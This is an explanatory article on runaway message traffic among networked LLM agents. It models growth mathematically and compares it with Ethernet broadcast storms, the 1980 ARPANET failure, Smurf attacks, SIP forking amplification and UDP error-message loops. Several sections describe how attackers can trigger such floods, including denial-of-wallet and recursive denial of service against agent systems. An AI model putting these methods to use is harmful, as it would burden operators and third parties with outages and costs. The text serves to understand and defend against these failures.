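# Coordination storms: runaway message traffic in networks of AI agents

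## What a coordination storm is and when one grows

A coordination storm is a run of messages among AI agents in which each message triggers more messages, until the agents or a service they share become overloaded or the agents' budgets run out. An attacker can start one on purpose, but one can also start by accident, for example when a routine announcement goes to a group whose members all have instructions to respond.

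An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, that runs repeatedly with tools, some form of memory and a way to send messages. Several agents that exchange messages or share a workspace make up a multi-agent system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company where one agent processes new hires and has to coordinate with others that set up computer access and payroll. When a message arrives, the software around the model adds it to the model's input, along with the agent's instructions and some of the earlier conversation, and the model produces text. That text may include a message to another agent, which handles it the same way.

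Determining whether such traffic is growing requires counting deliveries as well as messages. A delivery is the arrival of one message at one agent. A broadcast is a message that goes to every agent in a group, so a broadcast to 100 agents is one message and 100 deliveries. Deliveries drive the growth because each one may prompt a response. They also cost money even when no response follows, because model providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. A token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than an English word.

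### Other names for overlapping problems

The term "coordination storm" has no settled definition in the literature. Security researchers use several other names for overlapping problems, but most of those names refer to a kind of harm (an outage, a large bill, a wrong decision), whether or not the number of messages grew.

"Recursive denial of service" probably comes closest. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable by exhausting it. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, apply the recursive version to the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard through which agents hand tasks to one another: repeated delegation ends in deadlocks or unbounded loops. Those two outcomes look nothing alike in a traffic log. In a loop the messages keep coming, while in a deadlock every agent waits for another and the traffic stops. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes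 a "computational denial of service" of the silent kind, in which an attacker sends queries built to be slow to process, the manager agent that hands out tasks bogs down, and all the agents that depend on it wait. Throughput falls to zero without any storm. (A storm could of course end the same way, if the flood landed on the manager.)

In a gossip protocol, each agent passes news to a few peers, who pass it to a few more. Two papers on these protocols use similar terms for different problems. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) warns of "amplification and flooding", a growth in traffic in which a small message multiplies through the network and an attacker exploits this by starting many bogus updates. It suggests hop counts and rate limits in response. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an "amplifying effect" in which a false statement from a single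 source reaches a large share of the agents. This effect is not a growth in traffic, since a true statement would have travelled by the same route and needed about as many messages.

The best-known labels come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community body that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run a model to excess. It includes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up pay-per-use bills that the operator cannot afford. The entry ranked tenth in the 2025 list and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, ranks sixth in the 2026 revision. A storm among agents would count as unbounded consumption, but so would a million requests from an attacker, even if no agent ever messaged another.

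OWASP's separate list for agents has an entry called "cascading failures". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with escalating impact. The security company Adversa AI quotes a longer OWASP description, in which the "propagation and amplification of faults" results in "measurable fan-out or systemic impact". Fan-out concerns traffic, but systemic impact need not, so a failure can fit this wording without extra traffic. SecureFlag, which trains software developers in security, puts "queue storms" and retry loops under the same heading as bad trades and wrong approvals.

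A cascade can do great damage with very little traffic. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent then orders materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. The agents send only a handful of messages, the same number they would have sent with the correct figure, but the company commits millions before a manager notices.

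MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, classifies these cases differently again. Its *Agentic Resource Consumption* category covers both "self-delegation loops", in which an agent keeps handing itself work, and instructions such as summarising one text a thousand times. Only the loop keeps creating new work. The thousand summaries are a large but fixed job that the agent could finish without messaging anyone.

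### The condition for growth

Suppose that an agent which receives a message responds with probability p, and that its response goes to k agents. The number k is the fan-out. One delivery then causes, on average, p × k new deliveries:

R = pk

R is the reproduction number, named after the figure epidemiologists use for the average number of people one patient infects. If the first message is delivered N times, the responses to it produce about N × R deliveries, the responses to those produce about N × R², and so on. When R is below 1, each generation of deliveries is smaller than the last, and the total approaches N / (1 − R). When R is above 1, each generation is larger, and the total grows without limit.

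Suppose a broadcast reaches 100 agents and each response goes to five of them. R is 0.5 if one delivery in ten draws a response and 2 if four in ten do.

| Generation | Deliveries at p = 0.1 (R = 0.5) | Deliveries at p = 0.4 (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the broadcast) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 800 |
| 5 | about 3 | 3,200 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 102,400 |
| Sum over generations 0 to 10 | about 200 | 204,700 |

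If each delivery triggers 0.5 new deliveries on average, an initial 100 lead to a total of 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200, and the traffic dies out after a few generations. If each delivery triggers two, the tenth generation alone has 102,400 deliveries, and it arrives after five minutes if agents take half a minute to answer.

The boundary lies at p = 1/k, which is 0.2 in this example, and traffic is already heavy just below it. The broadcast leads to 2,000 total deliveries at p = 0.19 and 10,000 at p = 0.198. Increasing the fan-out lowers the boundary. If the same 100 agents share one channel, where every response reaches the other 99, the boundary drops to p = 1/99, or about 0.01. A response rate of p = 0.1, which was below the old boundary, now gives an R of 9.9, even though the agents themselves haven't changed.

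It is natural to describe an LLM agent with a probability, because the same input does not always produce the same output. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats each agent as a closed unit that can only react to messages, and argues that rules written for deterministic programs have to be reinterpreted "in expectation" when the units are language models. R is an expectation of this kind, so individual runs can differ from it by chance and mislead a developer who is testing a system. If the p = 0.4 case starts with a message to one agent instead of a broadcast, there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent does not respond and nothing follows. Including the runs that die out later raises the chance of a quiet ending to about 64 per cent, even though R is 2. With 100 independent starting points, the chance that all of them die out is effectively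 zero. A system could therefore pass most of its small tests and still produce a storm the first time a message goes to every agent.

That calculation assumes that agents respond independently, which is doubtful. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built on the same or similar models tend to fail together on the same inputs, and that most multi-agent systems are built this way. Whether agents respond to a message could easily be correlated in the same way. An average p of 0.1 may mean that every message draws an answer from a tenth of the agents, or that nine messages in ten draw no answer and the tenth draws one from every agent. In the second case, if the replies resemble the message that provoked them, R for that episode is close to k, much higher than the average p suggests.

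The number p also changes during an episode. An agent may have instructions to acknowledge everything, or may drop out when its task is finished. According to the risk catalogue PromptRiskDB, a feedback loop can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour. Among agents, the same loop may do both at different times. So R is best read as the growth rate at a given moment.

### Four patterns of traffic

The formula treats all deliveries alike, but in practice a storm's growth depends heavily on who receives the reply and whether an agent may respond more than once. It helps to distinguish four patterns.

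The mildest case is a single burst of replies. All 100 agents answer the broadcast, each to the sender only, and the sender does not write back. This adds 100 deliveries, and then the traffic stops. The burst can still do harm because all 100 replies go to one agent, which may hit a limit on how much it can read or how fast it can work. But since the traffic does not sustain itself, a sharp peak in a log is not proof of a storm.

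In a reply loop, two agents keep answering each other with no stopping condition. For example, one thanks the other, and the other says it was glad to help. Here p = 1 and k = 1, so R is exactly 1 and traffic continues indefinitely at a constant rate. One message every ten seconds is 8,640 a day, which most monitoring would not flag as abnormal. Reid and colleagues list "conversational loops" among the ways agents fail to communicate. Even a small chance that an agent won't reply eventually ends the loop, but this can take a while. If each message has a 99 per cent chance of an answer, the exchange lasts 100 messages on average.

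Forwarding creates a limited amount of traffic, although it looks more alarming. Suppose each agent forwards a message to k others the first time it arrives and ignores every later copy. Early on, R may be close to k. As more agents see the message, more deliveries are duplicates, which aren't forwarded, and R falls to zero. In a group of n agents, forwarding adds at most n × k deliveries to the original ones, or 500 for 100 agents with k = 5. A harmful instruction could therefore reach every agent while total traffic stayed within a fixed, modest limit.

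The bound holds only if agents recognise messages they have already handled. Unlike a network switch, which forwards an exact copy, a language model may reword what it passes on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes messages that drift in meaning over successive rounds even when no single step contains an obvious error. A filter that compares texts could therefore mistake each rewording for a new message.

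Message traffic grows exponentially when agents keep replying to all. If each of 100 agents answers every message it receives, and each answer goes to the 99 others, one broadcast from outside leads to 100 deliveries, then 9,900, then 980,100. This is the closest counterpart to the broadcast storms of Ethernet networks. Growth continues until it reaches a limit, such as a provider's rate limit, the money in an account or the speed of the shared service.

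One kind of saturation is built into many agent systems. The 980,100 figure applies only if every delivery triggers its own run of the model. Often an agent instead works in turns, reading everything that has come in since its last turn and writing one answer. A hundred agents working this way produce 100 messages and 9,900 deliveries per round, however full their inboxes are. Traffic rises steeply once and then levels off, though it never stops by itself. Someone who saw only the first two rounds could not tell this pattern from exponential growth.

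### When agents differ

Real systems seldom consist of identical agents. In a common arrangement, one manager agent assigns work to several others. *CORBA* (2025), which describes an attack on multi-agent systems, represents such a system as a graph, with an edge between two agents if they may exchange information or pass instructions. To predict growth, one also needs a number for each direction of each edge, namely the average number of new deliveries that one delivery at agent j causes at agent i.

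These numbers form a square matrix M. If a list x holds the number of deliveries each agent receives in one generation, Mx gives the expected list for the next generation, and applying M t times gives the expected list t generations later. Over many generations, the average growth factor per generation approaches the largest eigenvalue of M. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales a pattern without changing its proportions, so the largest one is the growth factor of the mix of traffic that grows fastest or shrinks slowest. This eigenvalue replaces R, so traffic dies out when it is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. When all agents have the same p and k, the largest eigenvalue is pk.

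A plain average over the agents can give the wrong answer. Consider a manager with ten workers. When the manager receives a message, it writes to all ten workers half the time, which makes five deliveries on average. A worker that receives a message replies to the manager with probability 0.3. The average over the eleven agents is (5 + 10 × 0.3) / 11, or about 0.73, which looks safe. But one delivery to the manager causes an average of five to the workers, and those five cause an average of 1.5 back to the manager, so traffic grows by half on each round trip. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, because a round trip takes two generations.

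The calculation also shows that getting the workers to reply less than one time in five would bring this system below the threshold, with no change to the manager. Quiet agents do not offset busy ones, because the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is never smaller than that of any subset of the agents. Two agents that always answer each other therefore keep it at 1 or above, even if the other 98 send no messages.

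### Why cost can grow faster than the number of messages

A language model keeps no running memory of a conversation between one call and the next. The usual remedy is to send it the whole conversation again each time. Suppose every turn adds m tokens of text, and the agent whose turn it is rereads everything so far. The first turn takes m tokens of input, the second 2m, the third 3m. After T turns the total is

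m × T(T + 1) / 2

which grows roughly with the square of T. With 200 tokens a turn, a conversation of 100 turns contains 20,000 tokens of text, and the agents will have read about one million to produce it. At 200 turns the text has doubled and the reading has roughly quadrupled, to about four million.

In a reply loop, each message costs more than the one before because the agents reread a growing conversation, even if the number of messages per minute stays constant. Costs rise faster when more agents share the conversation. If ten agents each post once a round, the text grows ten times as fast, and all ten reread it. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the cost per message still grows with the length of the conversation. Under pay-per-use billing, a reply loop can therefore cause what OWASP calls denial of wallet without an attacker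 or a rise in the message rate.

The quadratic growth ends when the conversation fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The software then has to cut or summarise older text, and the model processes roughly that maximum on every later turn. Reid and colleagues report that agents may also lose earlier instructions or drift from their roles as the window fills. An instruction given at the start, such as to stop after ten exchanges, is among the oldest text and so may be among the first to be cut or summarised.

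## Broadcast storms in computer networks

Network engineers dealt with self-sustaining message traffic decades before anyone connected language models to each other. Two cases are simple enough to trace message by message: the broadcast storm in Ethernet, the standard technology for wired local networks, and the October 1980 failure of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In both, machines follow fixed forwarding rules, so the growth in traffic can be calculated from the rules and the wiring without estimating any probabilities.

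### One frame in a loop of switches

A switch, called a bridge in older papers, has several ports, each of which takes a cable to a computer or another switch. Data crosses an Ethernet in units called frames. When a broadcast frame comes in on one port, the switch sends a copy out of every other port. It does the same with a frame for a single computer if it has not yet recorded where that computer is. Networks depend on this copying in normal operation. For example, a computer that needs a neighbour's hardware address broadcasts an Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) query, and the neighbour answers.

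Ethernet had broadcast before it had switches. *Rethinking the Service Model*, by Myers, Ng and Zhang, describes the Ethernet of 1973 as a single shared channel on which one broadcast reached every computer directly. No device forwarded frames, so they needed no hop limit. Ethernet frames still have no hop limit, although switches now forward them many times.

Take three switches, A, B and C, each with a cable to the other two. A computer attached to A sends one broadcast.

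1. A sends one copy to B and one to C.
2. B sends the copy it got from A on to C, and C sends its copy on to B.
3. C sends the copy it got from B on to A, and B sends the copy it got from C on to A.
4. A sends the copy from C on to B, and the copy from B on to C, which repeats step 1.

Two copies therefore circulate endlessly, one in each direction, so R between the switches is exactly 1. On each lap, every switch also delivers two copies to each of its computers, including the one that sent the broadcast.

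Myers and colleagues warn that a loop can turn a single broadcast into an exponentially increasing number of copies. That doesn't happen with three switches connected in a triangle, because a switch that receives a copy from one of the other two can forward it only to the other. With four switches, each connected to the other three, a switch forwards each copy it receives to two others, so every copy becomes two. If all the switches have the same number of cables to other switches, R (the number of copies each copy becomes) is that number minus one.

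| Step | Copies sent between switches, three switches (R = 1) | Copies sent between switches, four switches (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,536 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,572,864 |

An R of 1 is enough to bring the network down because switches are fast. If each switch takes ten microseconds to pass on a frame, a lap of the triangle takes 30 microseconds, and every computer receives about 67,000 copies of the same broadcast per second. New broadcasts keep joining the old ones. On a network of 2,456 computers at Carnegie Mellon University, Myers and colleagues counted an average of 89 ARP queries per second. A gigabit cable carries at most about 1.5 million of the smallest frames per second, so in this example 45 circulating broadcasts would fill it. At 89 new broadcasts per second, the cable would be full in about half a second. From then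 on, the switches would drop frames, including useful ones.

A frame addressed to one computer can also get caught in a loop, but it doesn't multiply as long as each switch has recorded a port for that computer. The storm tends to corrupt those records. A switch records the port on which frames from a computer arrive, and when copies of an old frame come back through another port, the switch overwrites the correct entry with a wrong one.

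### Perlman's spanning tree

Perlman (1985), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Computation of a Spanning Tree*, gives two reasons why forbidding loops in the wiring is an unattractive remedy. A network without loops has no spare path when a cable or switch fails, and somebody will eventually plug a cable into the wrong place. Her algorithm leaves the extra cables in place and has the switches stop using them for data. The remaining links form a spanning tree, a set of links that connects the whole network without loops.

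1. Every switch has a unique ID number. At the start each switch treats itself as the root of the tree and sends its neighbours short HELLO messages that contain the root's ID, the sender's distance from the root and the sender's own ID.
2. When a HELLO arrives with a lower root ID than the one a switch has stored, the switch adopts the lower one. The switch with the lowest ID in the network thus becomes the root for all of them.
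3. Every other switch sets its distance to one more than the smallest distance it has received, and keeps the link over which that HELLO came.
4. On each cable, the switch closer to the root forwards data. If two are equally close, the one with the lower ID does it.
5. Each switch puts its remaining links into a backup state. HELLO messages still cross them, but the switch sends no data there and ignores any that arrives.

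If A, B and C have the IDs 1, 2 and 3, A becomes the root, and B and C both keep their links to it. B and C are equally far from A, so B, which has the lower ID, forwards data on the cable between them, and C puts its end into backup. The broadcast from A's computer now crosses the cables between switches three times, from A to B, from A to C, and from B to C. C ignores the copy from B, and the traffic ends.

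The HELLO messages continue for as long as the network runs. If the root fails, the other switches discard its information once it grows too old and compute a new tree, which may open a backup link. A loop can form if one switch opens a link before another has closed one. Perlman judged loops far more serious than a temporary loss of connection, so her timers make a switch wait before it opens a link. This wait led to an outage of 30 to 50 seconds after a failure, according to Myers and colleagues.

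A later version, Rapid Spanning Tree, was meant to cut the outage to a small fraction of a second. Myers and colleagues simulated it on networks of 4 to 20 switches and found that a root crash in a fully connected network caused at least five seconds of disruption. This happened because outdated messages about the failed root circulated in another loop, and some switches accepted them as current. The messages stopped only when an age counter, which rose at each hop, reached its maximum. In larger ring networks, a safety limit of one control message per port per second also slowed the repair.

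A spanning tree also reduces a network's usable capacity. *Transparent Interconnection of Lots of Links (TRILL)* (Touch and Perlman, 2009) gives the example of a ring of N switches in which the tree disables one link. Traffic between the two switches that link connected then takes N − 1 hops instead of one.

### Storm control and smaller broadcast domains

Many switches also offer storm control, which stops forwarding incoming broadcasts when they exceed a threshold set by the administrator. The loop remains, and traffic stays near the threshold until someone finds the cable, but the administrator can reach the equipment in the meantime. Storm control blocks useful broadcasts along with circulating ones. Myers and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore block everyone's ARP queries by sending enough broadcasts to trigger the limit.

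Administrators can also limit the size of the broadcast domain, the set of computers a broadcast can reach. Routers, the devices that join separate networks, normally don't pass Ethernet broadcasts on, so a storm stays on its own side of the router. Administrators can create the same separation in software by assigning ports to virtual local area networks (VLANs). Touch and Perlman put the practical size of a single bridged network at around 1,000 computers, and that of a large installation at 100,000 computers in 1,000 VLANs of 100 each.

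Smaller domains help even where there is no loop. If every computer sends a few broadcasts, the number each one receives rises in proportion to the size of the domain, and total deliveries rise with the square of that size. Myers and colleagues extrapolated from a peak of 1,150 ARP queries per second on the Carnegie Mellon network to a network of a million computers. Each computer would receive about 468,000 queries per second, or 239 megabits per second, more than twice what a standard connection of the time could carry. The estimate is rough, because it rests on 12 hours of data from one site and assumes that queries grow linearly with the number of computers, but it describes an overload in which R is zero, since no computer rebroadcasts anything.

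### Where hop limits came from

Hop limits are older than Ethernet. Boehm and Baran (1964), in *Digital Simulation of Hot-Potato Routing in a Broadband Distributed Communications Network*, simulated a network of 49 stations for the US Air Force. Each message carried a "handover number", which rose by one at every relay, and a station dropped any message whose number exceeded a maximum (40 in several runs). Because the number showed how far a message had travelled, stations could also use it to work out which neighbour was closest to each origin. When Boehm and Baran traced individual messages, they found some that two stations kept passing back and forth, and they changed the switching rules to stop this. They also found that some messages hit the limit and were lost, a problem they left to a later study in the series.

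By 1980 the hop limit was explicitly a defence against loops. *Pup* (Boggs, Shoch and colleagues, 1980) describes a network design for Xerox in which every gateway between networks raised a packet's hop count. If the count overflowed, the gateway presumed the packet was in a loop and discarded it. The count had four bits, so the sixteenth gateway was the last a packet could reach. Internet packets have a counter called time to live, which routers lower at each hop.

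A hop limit stops any loop eventually, but the total can still be large if copies multiply on the way. With a limit of 16 steps, the broadcast stops after 32 copies among three switches and after 196,605 among four. A lower limit would reduce the total, but the limit can't be shorter than the longest legitimate route, and a message may go round a short loop several times within that distance. IEEE 802's *Exact Hop Count*, a working note from the body that standardises Ethernet, discusses a case in which a packet could pass each switch in a simple loop up to three times before the count ran out.

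Recognising duplicates limits the number of copies much more tightly. *Taking an AXE to L2 Spanning Trees* proposes giving each packet a number that, combined with the sender's address, identifies it uniquely while it is in transit. Each switch forwards a packet once and drops every later copy, however the switches are connected. Four fully connected switches would then send nine copies among themselves, three in the first step and six in the second.

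### The ARPANET failure of October 1980

The ARPANET connected sites across the United States through switching computers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs). On 27 October 1980 the whole network became unusable for several hours, even though it already had a rule against forwarding duplicates. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981), also published as the internet document RFC 789, explains the failure.

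Each IMP sent out a status message at least once a minute, reporting the state of its lines to its neighbours. When an IMP received an update, it compared the sequence number with that of the last update it had accepted from the same origin. If the new one was later, the IMP stored it and sent it to all its neighbours, including the one it came from, which treated the returned copy as an acknowledgement. The IMP did not forward older updates. An update normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Each IMP accepted it only once, which limited the traffic.

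All of this depended on the comparison. The sequence number had six bits, so it ran from 0 to 63 and then began again at 0, and a higher number was not always a later one. The rule was that n is later than m if either

- n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or
- n < m and m − n > 32.

When engineers examined the memory of several IMPs, they found nearly all the buffers full of updates from IMP 50. The updates had only three sequence numbers, which repeated in the queue in the order 8, 40, 44.

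| Last accepted | Arriving | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40 > 8, difference 32, which is at most 32 | later |
| 40 | 44 | 44 > 40, difference 4, which is at most 32 | later |
| 44 | 8 | 8 < 44, difference 36, which is more than 32 | later |

An IMP always counted one of the three updates as later than the one it had accepted last. It accepted that update, sent it to all its neighbours, and was ready to accept the next. Rosen gives no count of updates over time, but they piled up until they filled most of the buffers, and on some machines all of them. That left no room for the short messages that neighbouring IMPs used to test their lines, so the software marked working lines as down.

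The designers had tried to prevent overload by capping each IMP at a dozen new updates a minute. The cap didn't help because IMP 50 had broken down and was off the network, so it generated no updates during the outage. All the traffic came from forwarding, which had no cap.

The three numbers should never have existed at the same time. At 12 updates a minute, getting from 8 to 40 takes more than two and a half minutes, and by then update 8 should have been long gone. The binary forms suggest an explanation:

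- 44 = 101100
- 40 = 101000
- 8 = 001000

Dropping one bit from 44 gives 40, and dropping another gives 8. Apart from their sequence numbers, the three updates were identical. Rosen concludes that there was probably only one real update, number 44, and that a faulty IMP corrupted it twice. He allows that 8 could have been the original and gained bits, but that kind of fault was rarer. A checksum protected updates in transit. But an IMP that had to retransmit an update rebuilt it from a table in memory, and checking that table at every access would have taken too much processing time. The hardware could check for dropped bits, but operators had switched that check off because it raised too many false alarms, each of which halted the machine.

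Restarting a single IMP didn't help, because its neighbours sent it the same updates again as soon as it reconnected. Restarting all the IMPs at the same time would have cleared the problem, but the engineers had no quick way to do that. Instead, they patched the IMPs to ignore anything from IMP 50. They worked out this fix within an hour, but installing it took several more hours because they could control most IMPs only through the network that had failed.

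For the longer term, the engineers replaced "≤ 32" with "< 32" in the rule. With that change 40 is no longer later than 8, so this cycle can't form. Rosen warned that related problems might still arise, and the numbers 8, 36 and 44 do form a cycle under the new rule. Here 44 counts as later than 36 because it is 8 above, 36 as later than 8 because it is 28 above, and 8 as later than 44 because it is 36 below. Losing one bit turns 44 into 36, and losing two others turns it into 8. Rosen wanted a general alarm that would detect when any process used too much of a machine and put the machine into a state from which operators could reload it.

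### How agents differ from switches

The conditions for an Ethernet storm can all occur among agents. A shared channel copies each message to every member, agents that can write to each other form cycles, and they can pass a message on any number of times unless a developer adds a hop limit. Agents can also have the ARPANET's control problem, because an operator's order to stop has to wait behind the storm's messages if it arrives through the same inbox.

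Unlike a switch, which forwards every broadcast, an agent may decline to pass a message on. Suppose three agents in a triangle each pass on a message with probability 0.9. R falls from 1 to 0.9, and the two initial copies lead to about 20 deliveries on average before the traffic dies out. Among four fully connected agents at the same probability, R would be 1.8, and traffic would still grow quickly.

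Agents reword messages, which makes duplicates hard to spot. This is the reverse of the ARPANET fault, in which messages with identical contents acquired different labels. Software around the agents could label each message, but it would have to decide when a reworded message should keep its old label.

The spanning tree is probably the remedy that transfers worst to agent networks. It works because a switch never sends a frame back out of the port it came in on, so traffic can't loop if the wiring has no loops. But agents reply to the sender, so two agents connected by a single link can get into a reply loop even though their network is a tree.

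The main advantage of agent networks is that storms grow more slowly in them. At ten microseconds a step, traffic between switches can double ten times in a tenth of a millisecond. Ten doublings among agents take minutes, so a person could intervene if someone is watching. However, an extra Ethernet frame costs practically nothing, whereas a storm among agents can run up a large bill long before it uses up the capacity of any network link.

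## Amplification attacks and reply loops between automatic responders

Many machines on the internet answer messages automatically, whereas switches only pass them on. For example, a computer returns a test message to its apparent sender, and a mail program replies that its owner is on holiday. These automatic replies have caused floods of traffic, both through attacks and by accident. Some floods stop as soon as the attacker stops sending, while others continue without further input.

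### Smurf attacks

The Smurf attack of the late 1990s used ping, a test in which one computer sends another a short request and gets the same data back. Some networks accepted ping requests sent as a directed broadcast, a packet addressed to every computer on a distant network. Such a packet crosses the internet like any other until the last router broadcasts it. The attacker sent a ping request to a network's broadcast address and put the victim's address in the sender field, so every computer that answered sent its reply to the victim.

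If 200 computers answer, one request produces 200 replies. Requests and replies are about the same size, so an attacker who sends one megabit per second directs 200 megabits per second at the victim. The amplification factor, here the traffic that reaches the victim divided by the traffic the attacker sends, is 200. Each request causes a single burst of replies, as when 100 agents answer one broadcast, except that the forged sender address directs the burst at a bystander. Computers don't respond to ping replies, so the traffic ends after one generation, and the attacker has to keep sending requests to sustain the flood.

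The 1995 requirements for internet routers allowed directed broadcasts by default, although administrators could turn them off. *Changing the Default for Directed Broadcasts in Routers* (Senie, 1999) required routers to block them unless someone turned them on. The change had few drawbacks, because attacks appeared to be the only use of directed broadcasts on the internet backbone. However, it applied only to new routers and did not stop attackers from forging sender addresses. Senie still considered the best defence to be ingress filtering, in which a provider drops packets from its own customers if their sender addresses don't belong to its network.

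### Call requests that multiply

A Smurf attack multiplies messages once, but in internet telephony the multiplication could happen at every hop. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls through proxies, servers that look up where a person can be reached and forward the call request there. If someone has registered several devices, the proxy sends a copy to each, which is called forking. A registered destination can also be another account on a different proxy.

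*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack in which the attacker makes accounts forward to each other. Suppose accounts A1 and B1 on one server each forward to both A2 and B2 on another, and A2 and B2 each forward to both A1 and B1. One call request to A1 then becomes two requests on the second server, four on the first, then eight on the second. Every request is forwarded to two accounts, so R is 2.

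SIP has a hop limit, Max-Forwards, with a recommended starting value of 70. Each proxy lowers it by one, so the requests reach zero after 70 hops. Generation 0 is the attacker's single request, generation 1 has two requests, and generation 70 has 2⁷⁰. The total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁷⁰ = 2⁷¹ − 1

or about 2.4 × 10²¹ requests, half of them in the last generation. Real servers would fail long before that, because a proxy has to keep a record of every request that is still open, and near the end there would be at least 2⁷⁰ of those.

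An attacker can even do this with one account on one server. The attacker lists the account's own address twice as a forwarding destination, with a different meaningless label each time. The server treats the two entries as separate destinations but ignores the labels when it looks up the account, so both copies of a message return to the same account.

Developers tried a version of the attack at SIPit, an event where they test their products against each other, using more than two proxies that each allowed at most 20 hops. They started it with a handful of messages, let it run for several hours, and from that estimated that it would have taken just under ten days to finish. Sparks and colleagues estimated three trillion years for a limit of 70 hops. That looks too low, since 50 more doublings would turn ten days into about 30 trillion years.

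A few proxies rebooted during the test and then rejoined the attack, much as restarted machines did in the ARPANET failure. Sparks and colleagues conclude that stopping such an attack on the open internet might require all the affected operators to act together. Cleanup can also add to the load, because proxies send time-out messages and cancellations through the same tree when requests stay open too long.

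### Loop detection and Max-Breadth

A hop limit of 19 would stop the attack on two servers at about a million requests. Sparks and colleagues rejected a lower limit because it might break existing networks, and introduced two other controls instead.

The first is loop detection. Every SIP request carries a list of the proxies it has passed through. A proxy that forks a request now adds a short code to its own entry, computed from the requested address and any other fields that determine where the request goes next. When a proxy finds its own entry in an arriving request's list, it computes the code again. If the codes match, the request has looped, and the proxy rejects it. If they differ, the request is on its way to a different destination, which is normal when one account forwards to another, so the proxy lets it through.

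In the attack on two servers, this leaves 14 requests after the attacker's own:

| Generation | New requests | Requests the proxies reject | Requests the proxies fork again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Two of the four requests in generation 2 are for A1, where the attack began, so the first server rejects them. The other two are for B1 and fork again. By generation 4, every request is for an account already on its path. The checks add some work, but a request that crosses n proxies needs at most n(n + 1)/2 of them, or 2,485 for 70 proxies.

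Loop detection works much less well against an attacker with more accounts. Suppose there are N accounts and each forwards to all N, including itself. A path loops only when it reaches an account for the second time, so requests can travel through the accounts in every possible order. The number of requests is

N!/(N − 1)! + N!/(N − 2)! + … + N!/0!

which is about 2.7 × N! for all but the smallest N. Three accounts give 15 requests, six give 1,956 and ten give 9,864,100. Twelve would give about 1.3 billion, even with every proxy checking for loops.

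Max-Breadth, the other control, limits how many branches of a request can be active at the same time. Each request carries a number, with a recommended value of 60, and a proxy that forks the request divides that number among the copies. If a proxy receives a request with a value of 4 and has eight destinations to try, it can try four at once with a value of 1 each. When one of them fails, the proxy uses its share to try a fifth. A request with a value of 1 can still go to several destinations, but only one at a time.

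Because proxies reuse these shares, Max-Breadth does not lower the total number of requests. If 60 branches each handled one request per second, the attack with ten accounts would still produce 9.9 million requests, but over about 46 hours, which would give operators time to notice and disable the accounts. But an attacker could send many original requests, each with its own allowance of 60.

Sparks and colleagues considered a stricter version in which a proxy could not reuse a share, so one request could cause at most 60 others. They rejected it because legitimate calls would reach fewer destinations, and they believed it would break existing services. Designers of agent systems face a similar choice between limiting the work in progress and limiting the total work a task can cause.

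Both controls, and the hop limit, depend on information that travels with the request. If a call leaves SIP for the ordinary telephone network and then comes back, a gateway may have dropped that information, so the request looks new. Some gateways remove it on purpose to hide details of a customer's network. If a loop passes through two of these gateways, neither can detect it.

### Error messages that answer each other

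A loop between two servers can continue without any forking. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) found many internet servers that respond to an error message with another error message. The servers run common services such as the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into internet addresses, the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which sets clocks, and the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP). Six older services are also affected, including one that returns whatever it receives. All of these services can use UDP, a simple way of sending packets that lets a server answer without first checking that the sender's address is genuine.

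To start a loop, an attacker sends server A an error message with server B's address in the sender field. A responds to B with an error message, B responds to A, and so on. Each delivery causes exactly one more, so R is 1. The time-to-live counter on internet packets cannot stop this, because every response is a new packet with a fresh counter. Even the attacker can't stop the loop once it is running, according to *Loop DoS*, an announcement from CISPA, the German research centre where the three authors work.

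Suppose an attacker sends 100 forged packets per second for one minute and then stops. In a Smurf attack through a network of 200 computers, the victim receives 20,000 replies per second during that minute and none afterwards. If each packet instead starts a separate loop, and each server takes ten milliseconds to respond, then after a minute 6,000 loops are running and producing 600,000 packets per second. Blocking the attacker would end the Smurf attack, because its traffic depends on the attacker's current sending rate, but all 6,000 loops would keep running because loop traffic depends on the total number of packets already sent.

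Packet loss eventually ends such a loop, because the loop has only one packet in transit at a time and UDP does not resend lost packets. If the network loses one packet in 1,000, the average loop ends after 1,000 packets, or ten seconds in this example. A loop that helps overload a link also makes losses more likely. To sustain the traffic, the attacker would have to keep restarting loops, so the attack would become an ordinary amplification attack with a factor of about 1,000.

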